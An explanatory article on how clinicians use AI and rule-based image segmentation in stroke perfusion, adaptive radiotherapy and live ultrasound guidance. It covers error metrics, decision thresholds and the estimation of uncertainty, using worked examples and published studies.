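# When clinicians should act on AI image segmentation under time pressure: showing uncertainty and deferring to human review

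## What segmentation tools do and which decisions cannot wait

Medical image segmentation labels each point in a scan by the structure it belongs to, for example as bladder, tumour or neither. In a three-dimensional scan, the points are small blocks called voxels. The voxels that share a label form a mask, and the line around the mask's edge on each slice is a contour. Many clinicians still draw contours by hand, but software can now produce a first version in about a minute. In some treatments, a doctor then has only minutes or seconds to judge whether that version is good enough to act on and whether there is time for someone else to review it.

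### From a mask to a number or a plan

The simplest use of a mask is to measure volume by counting its voxels. If each voxel measures 1 by 1 by 5 mm, 200 of them make a millilitre, and a mask of 14,000 voxels has a volume of 70 ml. Several stroke trials used 70 ml as the upper limit for brain tissue already lost. If a patient's true volume is 60 ml, a mask that wrongly includes 2,000 extra voxels reaches that limit.

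In radiotherapy, the mask supplies the contours used to plan treatment. *Towards fast human-centred contouring workflows for adaptive external beam radiotherapy* (Chaves de Plaza, Mody et al., 2022) divides these contours into targets, which contain tumour cells, and organs at risk, which are nearby healthy structures. The main target is the clinical target volume, which is the tumour plus the surrounding tissue where microscopic spread is likely. Planning software adds a margin around it to allow for movement and error, then searches for a set of beams that gives the target its prescribed dose and keeps the organs below their limits. This produces a dose distribution, a map of how much radiation each voxel will receive. The software locates the tumour only from the contour, so if the contour is in the wrong place, the dose will be too.

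The third use is to display the mask as a coloured overlay on a live image. No further calculation uses the mask, so it affects only where the operator looks and moves.

### Scoring a mask, and why the reference is uncertain

Researchers usually judge a mask by comparing it with a reference contour that an expert drew on the same scan. The most common score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume the two masks share divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Surface distance is the gap, in millimetres, between each point on one outline and the nearest point on the other. Papers report the average gap, the largest gap, or the value that 95% of the gaps stay below.

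Suppose an expert outlines a spherical tumour of 10 mm radius, and the software draws a sphere of 9 mm radius around the same centre. The volumes are 4.19 ml and 3.05 ml. The smaller sphere lies inside the larger, so they share 3.05 ml, and the Dice coefficient is 2 × 3.05 ÷ (4.19 + 3.05), or 0.84. The surface distance is 1 mm everywhere. If the tumour's radius is 30 mm and the surface distance is still 1 mm, the Dice coefficient rises to 0.95, because the missing shell is a smaller share of the tumour's volume. If the software instead traces this larger tumour (113 ml) perfectly except for a 2 ml finger-like projection 15 mm long, it misses tissue that an oncologist would want to know about, yet the Dice coefficient is 0.99. The largest surface distance is about 15 mm.

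Both scores treat the expert's contour as the truth, which it isn't quite. Korreman and Ren (2025), in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, explain that image noise, weak contrast between neighbouring tissues and limited resolution leave some boundaries unclear, so competent clinicians draw them in different places and there is no definitive answer to score against. Contours also depend on the clinician's skill. Chaves de Plaza and colleagues observed one radiation oncologist who sometimes discarded a less experienced colleague's contour and started again. Another explained that a large throat tumour can hide the swallowing muscles, so whoever draws them has to know where they should run.

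If two oncologists' segmentations agree at a Dice score of 0.85, software that scores 0.85 against one of them may be no worse than the other oncologist. It may also be wrong in a place where both oncologists agree, and the Dice score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### Stroke: a fixed rule and a map in minutes

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery to the brain. In a thrombectomy, a specialist removes the clot through a catheter, usually threaded up from the groin. By the time of the scan, some brain tissue (the ischaemic core) is probably beyond saving. The tissue around it (the penumbra) is short of blood but might survive if flow returns. Perfusion software estimates the size of both.

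The scan behind the estimate is a short film. In the protocol that *Risk Stratification for Early Neurological Deterioration After Mechanical Thrombectomy* describes, staff inject contrast dye and the CT scanner images the brain repeatedly for 50 to 60 seconds. The software corrects for head movement, picks an artery and a vein as references, and follows the brightness of each voxel over time. It then has to work out how the tissue handled the dye. Morelli, Spallazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, write the relation as

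C(t) = AIF(t) ⊗ R(t)

where C is the dye curve in the tissue, AIF is the curve in the artery, and R is the fraction of dye still in the tissue at time t after an idealised instant injection. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, the blending of one curve with another. The scanner measures C and AIF; the software solves backwards for R. The height of the recovered response gives the blood flow, and the time at which it peaks is called Tmax.

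The software then applies a rule to label each voxel. RAPID, one of the most widely used packages, labels a voxel as core if its blood flow is below 30% of the flow in the matching region of the other hemisphere, and as underperfused if its Tmax exceeds 6 seconds. The mismatch is the underperfused volume minus the core volume, and is the software's estimate of how much tissue treatment could save. The mismatch ratio is the underperfused volume divided by the core volume.

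Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke*, describe a 70-year-old patient with a core of 57 ml inside an underperfused region of 224 ml, which gives a mismatch of 167 ml and a ratio of 3.9. They also describe a 94-year-old man with a core of 88 ml and an underperfused region of 136 ml, a ratio of 1.5. The DEFUSE 3 trial, which helped to establish thrombectomy between 6 and 24 hours after onset, required a core under 70 ml, a mismatch above 15 ml and a ratio above 1.8. The 70-year-old meets all three limits, but the 94-year-old's core is too large and his ratio is too low. These limits are no longer decisive, because Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, accept that some patients with larger cores also benefit.

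None of this involves a neural network. Morelli and colleagues state that the perfusion maps doctors use to select patients still come predominantly from predefined mathematics and thresholds. Vendors do sell neural networks in the same packages, for finding blocked arteries or sorting urgent cases, so a product labelled "AI" may still outline the core with the 30% rule. A segmentation network makes errors mostly where its training examples were few, inconsistent or unlike the current patient. The 30% rule has no training examples, so its errors have other causes.

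The choice of threshold is one cause. Buoso and colleagues show the scan of a 61-year-old woman whose underperfused region measured 125 ml at the usual 6-second cut-off, 182 ml at 4 seconds and 56 ml at 10 seconds. Her core was 40 ml at the 30% threshold and zero at 20%. Cut-offs differ between software packages, and Morelli and colleagues warn against using one package's threshold in another. Timing also matters, because tissue below 30% can still be alive very early after onset.

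Problems in the raw scan can also cause errors. A 79-year-old man with a paralysed right side moved during his scan, and RAPID returned a core of 0 ml although the damage was visible on his plain CT. The rule also performs badly in small deep strokes and at the back of the brain, where bone degrades the image. Buoso and colleagues show a stroke in the cerebellum, confirmed on MRI, for which both volumes were zero. More training data would not fix these errors because the rule is not learned from data, but a network trained on such maps could reproduce them.

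The best account of the timetable is *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed 970 thrombectomy patients at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, western Sweden. Some of them had their first scan at one of six smaller hospitals. The ambulance takes the patient directly to the CT scanner, where neurology and radiology staff are waiting. The neurologist examines the patient while the team prepares the scan. A plain CT comes first, then images of the arteries, then the perfusion scan, and the radiologist tells the neurologist the findings after each one. The on-call neurologist can also open the images and the software's maps in an app. At a smaller hospital, the ambulance crew waits 20 minutes in case the patient has to go on to Gothenburg. The thrombectomy team is on site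 during working hours and comes in from home at night, in under 30 minutes.

Two years after the region introduced its current software, the adjusted median time from plain CT was 6 minutes to the perfusion map and 35 minutes to groin puncture. Patients who started at a smaller hospital took much longer to reach groin puncture, about 99 minutes. The 603 patients in *Automated ischemic stroke lesion detection on non-contrast brain CT* also took longer, with a median of 71 minutes (interquartile range 44 to 110). Clinicians have only part of that interval to make the decision, because it also includes transporting and preparing the patient.

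### Radiotherapy: the patient on the table

In most radiotherapy, staff make one plan and deliver it over days or weeks, in sessions called fractions. During that time, bladders fill, bowels move and tumours shrink. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the team takes a new scan at the session and revises the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table.

*Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* describes the workflow on Ethos, a commercial system built for this kind of treatment. A radiation therapist positions the patient, takes a cone-beam CT (a scan made on the treatment machine), checks its quality and starts the automatic contouring. The therapist then calls the responsible physician by radio, and the patient waits on the table if the physician is slow to arrive. At the console, the physician corrects the contours where necessary. The system then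 calculates a new plan, and treatment begins after verification.

Staff divide the work in different ways. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* reports a trial of 34 prostate patients in which technologists corrected the nearby organs first, because the software uses them to place the target. When they corrected five such structures instead of two, physicians had to change the target in 11% of fractions rather than 61%, and the median target review fell from 5.6 minutes to 2.5. The median session lasted 24 minutes. *Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation for CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy* describes a feasibility study in which the network took about 1 minute to produce contours and physicians took 12.5 minutes on average to review and correct them. A junior doctor adjusted the contours slice by slice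 and a senior one confirmed the result, because the hospital's senior physicians were often busy.

Session length also varies by tumour and machine. For colon cancer, *Diagnostic CT–guided online adaptive radiotherapy for locally advanced colon cancer* reports a median session of 24.6 minutes, of which contour editing took 6.5, replanning 5.3 and the treatment beam 3.2. On a machine that combines treatment with MRI, the first 150 patients in *Facilitating 1.5T MR‐Linac adoption* spent a mean of 48 minutes on the table, and one session took 119 minutes. These figures aren't exactly comparable because, as *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* notes, some studies time only the contouring and replanning and others the whole visit. Still, a physician at the console seems to have between 2 and 13 minutes for the contours.

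That is very little time for this specialty. At the two Dutch centres that Chaves de Plaza and colleagues visited, the first set of contours for a head-and-neck patient took two to six hours, and a later update took one to two hours, all while the patient was at home. Head-and-neck cases involve more than twenty structures, so they are not directly comparable with prostate cases. Clinicians hurry partly to limit the patient's discomfort, but also because the anatomy keeps changing during the session, and a contour that takes too long to perfect may no longer match it.

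### Live guidance: seconds, and no approval step

An anaesthetist numbing an arm before surgery holds an ultrasound probe in one hand and a needle in the other. Segmentation software can colour the nerves, arteries and muscles on the screen as the probe moves. The anaesthetist sees the coloured frame and shifts the probe or advances the needle, and the software then labels the next frame. To keep up with 25 frames a second, it must label each one within 40 milliseconds. The anaesthetist has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether the area coloured as nerve really is the nerve. Overlays for keyhole surgery work in much the same way, for instance by shading the tissue around a gallbladder where it is safe to cut.

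During live guidance, an assistant or a nurse is usually in the room, but the person reading the overlay is also performing the procedure. There is no point at which someone looks at a finished output and accepts it, as stroke and radiotherapy teams do, because hundreds of new frames appear before a colleague could give an opinion on one.

### What the clinician can do

A clinician who has little time to act on a segmentation mask can use it as is, correct it, wait for a specialist, or decide without the mask. The setting determines how feasible each option is.

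Physicians can easily correct a segmentation in radiotherapy because they have editing tools and the new plan follows the edited contour. Neurologists have no comparable tools for a perfusion map. At most, they can go back to the source images, notice that the patient moved, and stop trusting a reported volume of 0 ml. In live guidance, the operator tilts the probe to try to get a better frame.

Waiting for a specialist is easy if the specialist is already there, as the radiologist is at the scanner in Gothenburg. It is difficult if a senior physician has to cross the hospital while a patient lies still with a filling bladder. If a needle is already in the patient's arm, waiting means stopping the procedure.

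Clinicians have workable ways to decide without the software. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not require perfusion imaging for thrombectomy in the first six hours after stroke onset, because two of the trials that proved the treatment works selected patients using a plain CT and evidence of a blocked artery. A radiotherapy team can fall back on the plan it approved before the course began. In one early Ethos series, which mixed real and simulated sessions, clinicians preferred the adapted plan in 95% of fractions and kept the original in the rest. An anaesthetist can ignore the colour overlay and read the greyscale ultrasound image underneath.

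## When a segmentation error changes the treatment

Many segmentation errors wouldn't change a patient's care, so it helps to know whether an error would before a clinician corrects the mask or keeps the patient waiting while someone else does. A geometric error is a gap between the software's outline and the correct one. A clinical error is a volume or dose that is wrong by enough to matter medically. A decision error changes the treatment. For example, the patient misses a thrombectomy that a correct outline would have led to, or has one that it would have ruled out.

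A large geometric error can leave the treatment unchanged. *Artificial intelligence software for assessing brain ischemic penumbra/core infarction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 64-year-old man whose left arm and leg were weak, which points to damage in the right half of the brain. The perfusion software reported a core of 30.4 ml and a mismatch ratio of 3.9, but put the core mainly in the left half. A CT five days later showed damage on the right and no obvious damage on the left, so the mask can hardly have overlapped the real infarct. The volumes still met the DEFUSE 3 limits, and a scan of the arteries showed the blockage on the correct side. The team removed the clot and restored blood flow.

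A tiny geometric error can also reverse a decision. If a core is a sphere of 68 ml and the software draws its boundary half a millimetre too far out all round, the mask measures 72 ml. The Dice coefficient is high, at 0.97, but the measured volume is now over a 70 ml limit.

Clinical errors don't always lead to decision errors either. If software reports a core of 5 ml and the truth is 25 ml, it is wrong by a factor of five, but both figures are far below the limit, so the decision is the same. In live guidance these distinctions nearly disappear, because the clinician guides the needle directly by the outline, without first calculating a volume or dose. An overlay that misplaces the edge of a nerve by 2 mm matters if the needle is about to pass that edge, but hardly at all if the needle is 3 cm away.

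### Distance from the cut-off

Where treatment depends on a cut-off, the risk of a decision error depends on how far the measurement lies from the cut-off, relative to the usual size of the error. Take an invented patient with a reported core of 62 ml in a hospital that uses a limit of 70 ml. Assume that the software's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 15 ml. The chance that the true core is above the limit is

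P = 1 − Φ((70 − 62) ÷ 15) = 1 − Φ(0.53) ≈ 0.30

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a second patient with a reported core of 20 ml, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations away and the chance is about 1 in 2,300. The software is equally imprecise in both patients. A neurologist who spends five minutes checking the source images gets something for the delay in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

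An error of 15 ml is realistic, judging by *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core* (Thormann, Faltass and colleagues, 2025). The study included 65 patients in Magdeburg whose blocked artery had been almost completely reopened. The median time from perfusion scan to thrombectomy was 47 minutes. When blood returns that soon, the tissue that eventually dies is a fair estimate of the core at the time of the scan. The researchers outlined the final infarct on a plain CT taken 10 to 25 hours after treatment and compared its volume with the core volumes from two packages, Siemens' syngo.via in three settings and the newer Cercare Medical Neurosuite. The standard deviation of the error was between 34 and 41 ml, and errors grew with the size of the infarct.

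Some of that spread can come from the infarct growing between the scan and the reopening, rather than from software error. But if 35 ml is closer to the truth, the first patient's chance of being over the limit rises to 41%, and the second patient's to 8%. Both figures are probably too high. Errors are smaller for small cores, which lowers the second patient's chance. Small cores are also much more common than large ones, so the first patient's reading of 62 ml is more likely to be an overestimate than the simple formula implies.

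The same study found that all methods sorted patients above or below cut-offs greater than 60 ml with roughly 90% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because three quarters of the infarcts were 26.4 ml or smaller. A program that classified every patient as below the cut-off would have been right at least three times in four.

### What the published error rates count

Published error rates for perfusion software run from under 2% to 100%, largely because the studies count different things.

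*Assessing the accuracy of automated CT perfusion software in excluding acute stroke* (Thormann, Faltass and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people with suspected stroke whose MRI, on average 68 hours later, showed no infarct. Any reported infarct core above zero therefore counted as a false positive. Cercare reported zero in 57 patients and 4.7 ml in the other. With a fixed threshold for blood volume, Syngo.via reported a core in all 58 patients (100%), with a median of 92 ml. Adding a smoothing filter reduced the median to about 38 ml, but every patient still had a false core. With the 30% blood-flow rule, the median was about 21 ml, but one patient had a reported core of 208 ml.

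With the first of those settings, well over half of these people would have exceeded a 70 ml limit, although none had an infarct. These errors are very large, but they could not have deprived anyone of a needed thrombectomy, because the study excluded patients with a blocked or narrowed artery and the rest had no clot to remove. A false core might still send a patient for an unnecessary MRI, or mislead a doctor who is considering a clot-dissolving drug late after onset. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept perfusion maps as a guide for that drug decision.

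Testing on a group without infarcts also checks only for false alarms, so a program that reported "0 ml" for everyone would have scored perfectly. In the 65 treated patients, who did have strokes, Cercare underestimated the infarct by 12 ml on average. Its largest reported core was 94 ml, although the largest infarct measured 273 ml.

Li and colleagues report that Shukun, a Chinese software package, was inaccurate for 3 of 22 patients (13.6%) at one hospital in Huizhou. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 35%. At least three senior specialists reviewed each output alongside the patient's symptoms and other scans, and an output counted as inaccurate if they disagreed with it. The rate therefore measures disagreement with experts, not the size of the software's error in millilitres.

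All 22 patients had a thrombectomy, including the three with inaccurate maps, so the 13.6% isn't a rate of wrong treatments either. One of the three was the man with the core in the wrong hemisphere. Another had moved his head during the scan, and the software missed the damage on his left side. The third was a 93-year-old man with a severe stroke. The software reported a core of 5.7 ml and an underperfused region of 4.2 ml, a ratio of 0.7. Relying on those figures would have wrongly ruled out treatment under DEFUSE 3, but an artery scan showed a blocked main artery on the left, and the doctors went ahead with the thrombectomy.

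His measurements also didn't meet the study's entry criteria, so someone must have used their judgement to include him. More importantly, the study included only people who had the procedure. If the software had wrongly ruled out a patient and the doctors had believed it, that patient would not appear in the data.

### Comparing one package with another

Most of the larger studies have no final infarct to measure against, so they run two software packages on the same scan and look for disagreement. *Comparative analysis of core and perfusion lesion volumes* (Suomalainen, Martinez-Majander and colleagues, 2022) did this for 1,606 patients with suspected stroke in Helsinki, using RAPID as the reference. It compared the core volumes and whether each package found a "target mismatch", defined by nearly the same thresholds as in DEFUSE 3.

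| Package compared with RAPID | Patients | Average gap in core volume | Spread around that average (95% of patients) | Target mismatch on RAPID only | Target mismatch on the other package only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIStar | 1,222 | 2 ml | ±24 ml | 5% | 3% |
| OLEA | 596 | 2 ml | ±35 ml | 1% | 23% |
| Syngo.via | 349 | 12 ml | ±104 ml | 4% | 17% |

On average, OLEA's core volumes were as close to RAPID's as MIStar's were. Yet OLEA and RAPID classified target mismatch differently in 24% of patients, three times as often as MIStar and RAPID did. Comparing only the core volumes would have missed this. The disagreement came mostly from the underperfused region, which OLEA detected in 98% of its patients and RAPID detected in 56% of the same group. The core contributed little because few patients had a core above 70 ml on any package.

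A disagreement between RAPID and OLEA about mismatch is only a possible decision error. Only 277 of the 1,606 patients had a thrombectomy, and 257 turned out to be stroke mimics, meaning they had not had a stroke or a transient ischemic attack. Where only OLEA found a mismatch, 22% of the patients were mimics. A doctor would normally have ruled out thrombectomy in those patients once the artery scan showed no blockage. RAPID isn't ground truth, so the study can't show which package was wrong.

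*AI stroke software differences don't affect thrombectomy eligibility*, Carey's report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers a study by Benjamin Alwood and colleagues at the University of Florida and elsewhere. The study compared two stroke software packages, Viz.ai and RAPID, in 362 cases from four centres, all with a blocked large artery. Viz.ai gave larger volumes, by an average of 8 ml for the core and 18 ml for the penumbra, but the share of patients who met the DEFUSE 3 criteria for thrombectomy did not differ significantly.

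This is expected, because a shift of 8 ml puts a patient over the 70 ml limit only if RAPID's figure was already between 62 and 70 ml, and few patients are in that band. The two shifts also partly offset each other, because a larger core counts against treatment while a larger penumbra counts in favour of it.

However, the headline is stronger than the finding, because two packages can identify the same share of patients as eligible without identifying the same patients. Also, on one Canon scanner at one centre, Viz.ai made 7% more patients eligible (p = 0.03). This could be chance. If the researchers tested each of their ten scanners separately, they would expect at least one such result about 40% of the time even with no real effect. But the volume differences came mainly from Canon scanners at two hospitals, so a real scanner effect is plausible. Alwood and colleagues advise hospitals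 to settle their scanning protocol with both the software vendor and the scanner manufacturer.

A single outlier can also distort comparisons between vendors. In 2020, Psychogios and colleagues compared four packages in 182 thrombectomy patients and concluded that RAPID's core volume tracked the patients' outcomes best, while VEOcore and syngo.via overestimated the core. In a 2021 reply letter, *Machine Outputs Must Be Checked*, Kellner and Urbach pointed to one patient on a supplementary chart whose core volumes from RAPID and VEOcore differed by about 2,131 ml, which is more than a whole brain. They estimated that excluding this patient would reduce the average difference from the published 13.4 ml to 1.5 ml.

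Kellner and Urbach work in Freiburg, where VEOcore's maker is also based, but readers can check their arithmetic. Dividing 2,131 ml by 182 patients gives 11.7 ml each, which is nearly all of the reported difference. The same output would probably have done no harm in clinical use, because no neurologist would believe a two-litre core. An error of 10 ml in a patient near the limit would barely change the average and would be much harder to notice.

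Kellner and Urbach also say it is too simple to judge the core by how disabled patients were afterwards, as Psychogios and colleagues did. They want researchers to compare the mask with an MRI taken after successful treatment and score the overlap. This score would have revealed that the core was marked in the wrong hemisphere, which a comparison of volumes would have missed.

### How far core volume still decides a thrombectomy

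All of these studies take the 70 ml limit as given, but it comes from trials that mostly treated people with small cores. According to *The evolution of personalized stroke thrombectomy*, the median core was 9.4 ml in DEFUSE 3 and 7.6 ml in DAWN, the other main trial of late thrombectomy. The limit marked the largest cores for which there was evidence, and nobody had shown that thrombectomy stopped working just above it.

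Six randomised trials have since tested thrombectomy in patients with large cores. They selected patients mainly by ASPECTS, a score a doctor reads from a plain CT. It starts at 10 and drops by one for each of ten brain regions that looks damaged, so a low score means a large stroke. Under earlier guidelines, patients needed a score of at least 6. *Predicting poor functional outcomes* describes how two of the trials combined the score with perfusion volumes: SELECT2 enrolled patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 or a core of at least 50 ml, and ANGEL-ASPECT enrolled those with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 or a core of 70 to 100 ml. The older limits would have excluded many of these patients.

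Thrombectomy helped patients with large strokes in two trials. In RESCUE-Japan LIMIT, 31% of treated patients could at least walk unaided after 90 days, compared with 12.7% of those given medical care alone. In SELECT2, 20.7% could live independently, compared with 7%. Most patients in both trials did badly even with thrombectomy, but considerably fewer than without it.

One of the six trials, TESLA, missed its main goal. *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core*, a meta-analysis of the trials, suggests a technical reason: doctors restored blood flow in only 73% of TESLA's treated patients, compared with 80% or more in the other trials.

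The 2026 American guideline follows the trials. *Predictors of functional outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* reports that the guideline now gives thrombectomy its strongest class of recommendation for patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5, both in the first 6 hours and from 6 to 24 hours. For scores of 0 to 2, Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) calls the procedure "reasonable" within 6 hours for selected patients who are under 80, had little or no disability before the stroke, and have no significant swelling that displaces the brain. These recommendations set no volume limit in millilitres.

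The 2023 guideline for Australia and New Zealand, quoted in *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke*, treats the extent of brain injury as one factor to weigh alongside frailty, other illnesses and the family's wishes.

For a previously healthy 65-year-old who arrives within six hours, then, an error that moves the core from 60 to 80 ml should no longer change the decision. It would have done so in a hospital that applied the DEFUSE 3 limits to everyone. Core volume still carries weight in a narrower set of cases:

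- **Late arrivals.** Prabhakaran and colleagues say only that perfusion imaging "can be useful" between 6 and 24 hours, if it is immediately available. But *ASPECTS as a surrogate marker of core-perfusion mismatch*, published in June 2026, still describes mismatch as the selection method that international guidelines recommend after 6 hours, and Helsinki's protocol required a perfusion scan for these patients. *Advances in Reperfusion Therapy and Cytoprotection for Acute Ischemic Stroke* adds that the benefit in large cores is best established within 6 hours, and that findings on safety are less consistent later.
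- **Patients whom the large-core trials mostly left out.** *Effectiveness of endovascular thrombectomy in large-core ischemic stroke* notes that the trials favoured younger people in good health, and that the American recommendation for scores of 3 to 5 has an age limit of 80. The 94-year-old with a core of 88 ml is too old for it. For people who were already disabled before the stroke, the guideline still asks for an ASPECTS of at least 6.
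- **Late clot-dissolving drugs.** For patients who wake up with symptoms or arrive 4.5 to 24 hours after onset, the guideline accepts automated perfusion maps as a way to decide who is eligible.

ASPECTS is also prone to error. *Predictors of functional outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* describes the score on plain CT as having limited agreement between readers and limited sensitivity to early damage. The recommendation for scores of 0 to 2 covers only the first six hours, so for a patient who arrives at hour ten, there is a strong recommendation for the procedure with a score of 3 but none with a score of 2. Disagreement between two doctors about a single region can now determine whether a patient has that recommendation, as a difference of a few millilitres did before.

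### Radiotherapy: where the dose falls steeply

Radiotherapy has no single cutoff like 70 ml. A contour error matters to the extent that it changes the dose to some tissue, and how much it does so depends on where the error is.

Some failures are easy to predict. A metal hip causes bright and dark streaks on a CT of the pelvis, which can hide the edge of the bladder or prostate. If a surgeon has removed or rebuilt an organ, the anatomy no longer resembles the network's training examples, and the software may label a loop of bowel as bladder. If slices are missing or the scan ends partway through the organ, the contour is incomplete, and the reported average dose covers only part of the organ.

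Gross failures seem to be uncommon. An abstract in the congress book of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026) describes a shape check on CT scans of lung cancer patients. In the test group, the check flagged a median of 1.8% of contours per structure. On review, typically about 40% of these were segmentation errors, and the rest were unusual anatomy or organs cut off at the end of the scan. The researchers have not yet measured how many errors the check missed.

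The effect of a smaller error follows from a simple approximation. If the dose changes by G grays per millimetre (the gray, Gy, is the unit of radiation dose) and the contour is off by d millimetres, the dose at the organ's real edge differs from the planned dose by about

ΔD ≈ G × d

Suppose a plan gives a tumour 60 Gy and the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre just outside the treated region. If the rectal wall lies in that region of falling dose, 2 mm closer to the tumour than its contour, it receives about 6 Gy more than the plan shows. At the far end of the bladder, where the dose might change by 0.1 Gy per millimetre, a 10 mm contour error changes the estimated dose by only 1 Gy.

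Planners try to make the dose fall as steeply as possible just outside the target's margin to spare the organs next to it, so an error in the target contour also moves the steep part of the dose. If the software draws a tumour of 10 mm radius 2 mm too small all round, the Dice coefficient is a poor 0.68. With a 5 mm margin, the whole tumour still lies inside the full-dose region, although the error has used up some of the allowance for movement. For the larger tumour, where the software missed a finger-like projection 15 mm long, the Dice coefficient was 0.99, but the tip of the projection lies 10 mm beyond the margin. If the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre, the tip receives about 30 Gy, half the prescribed dose.

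Researchers test how often this happens with real contours by making a plan from the software's contours and then calculating the dose inside the contours an expert drew. A prostate study from Uppsala in the same ESTRO book uses this method for treatment on a combined MRI and radiotherapy machine. Its margin is only 3 mm, which leaves less room for contour error than a wider margin would.

Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, reviewed studies of this kind. Automatic contours made no statistical difference to the dose, or a very small one, in 78% of the studies, and a significant difference in 22%. The review cites only seven studies for the first group and two for the second, so these percentages are imprecise. In one of the seven, with 20 lung plans, the average dose to five organs changed by no more than 0.155 Gy. In another,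 on cervical cancer, the differences stayed within 1 Gy and 1%. As the two tumours above would suggest, the Dice coefficient in that study correlated only weakly to moderately with the dose to the target.

These results are reassuring about the typical contour but provide little evidence about rare bad ones. A study of 20 plans will probably not include a failure that affects one contour in a hundred, and if it does, the average will dilute it. The studies also summarise the dose over a whole organ or target, and Baroudi and colleagues warn that subregions within a structure may matter too. An underdosed tip of 2 ml in a tumour of 113 ml is under 2% of the volume, so even the commonly reported dose to 98% of the target could look normal.

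In one of the two studies that did find a difference, the human contours may well have been less accurate than the software's. Thor and colleagues used a neural network to redraw the heart contours of patients in RTOG 0617, a lung cancer trial, and compared the results with the trial's own manual contours. The average heart dose was 3 Gy higher with the network's contours, and the doses calculated from them were more closely associated with survival than those from the manual contours.

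An error also matters more the more often it recurs. The Uppsala patients had seven sessions of 6.1 Gy, so a contour error in one session affected a seventh of the total dose. Gas in the bowel may spoil one scan and be gone by the next, but a metal hip is present in every scan. If the hip causes the network to make the same mistake at each session and the physician doesn't correct it, the error affects the whole course.

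In online adaptive treatment, clinicians also choose between the new plan and the original, and a contour error can lead them to choose the wrong one. The system calculates the dose of both plans on the contours of the day. If those contours leave out part of the tumour, that part counts in neither calculation. The new plan can then look better because it spares an organ more, even though the original, with its wider or differently placed dose, covered the omitted part and the new plan does not.

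## How a model estimates its own uncertainty

Studies of earlier patients give a program's typical error, but its accuracy can vary from scan to scan. A segmentation network can estimate its uncertainty at each voxel of an individual scan, and software can display these estimates as an uncertainty map. The map helps a clinician only if the uncertainty is high where the segmentation is wrong.

### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

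Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the image, such as noise or blur, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a tumour fades into the surrounding tissue over 4 mm, and oncologists disagree about where it ends. If half of them would include a voxel, the best probability the model can give it is 0.5. A thousand more training scans with the same blur wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, although a sharper scan might.

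Suppose a surgeon has replaced a patient's bladder with a pouch made from bowel. Even if the scan is perfectly sharp and a radiologist who knows about the operation can outline the pouch, a network trained without examples of such pouches may label it as bowel. A sharper scan wouldn't help, but more training examples probably would. A second reviewer can correct this error, but can only add another opinion about the blurred edge.

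Few real cases are clearly aleatoric or epistemic. Korreman and Ren list normal variation in anatomy as aleatoric and rare anatomy as epistemic, though the two kinds of anatomy differ mainly in how common they are. Korreman and Ren suggest that a single figure combining both types of uncertainty may be more practical for clinicians.

### Four estimators and their computing time

**Output probability.** For each voxel, a network calculates a score z and converts it to a probability:

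p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. The mask normally includes every voxel above 0.5, and the distance from 0.5 is used to measure certainty. Measuring certainty this way takes no extra time, because the network calculates the probabilities anyway.

However, the probabilities tend to be too extreme. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 1,351 brain tumour cases and tested it on cases held back from training. Near the tumour, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too high.

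Monte Carlo dropout runs the same scan through the network many times, with a different random share of the network's units switched off in each pass. Each pass produces a slightly different probability map. The software averages the maps to get its prediction and uses their spread as its estimate of uncertainty. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from depending on any one unit, but in this method they leave it on afterward, as *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan repeatability* describes for kidney MRI.

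The developer trains only one network, but the hospital's computer has to run it repeatedly. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) ran the network 20 times per patient and give 10 to 50 runs as the usual range. They added dropout to a network that someone else had already trained, so a developer can use the method without training a new network from scratch.

To build an ensemble, the developer trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting points, and the software runs the scan through all of them. The networks often settle on different solutions, which gives more varied answers than switching off parts of one network. The developer does most of the computing, during training. Each of the three networks in Shet and colleagues' ensemble took about 29 hours to train on a high-end processor. At the hospital, a five-network ensemble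 processes each scan only five times, once per network.

An ensemble can also combine different programs. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) found that three programs for outlining the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, performed better together than any one of them did alone. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were well calibrated on three datasets and rose when patients had moved during the scan.

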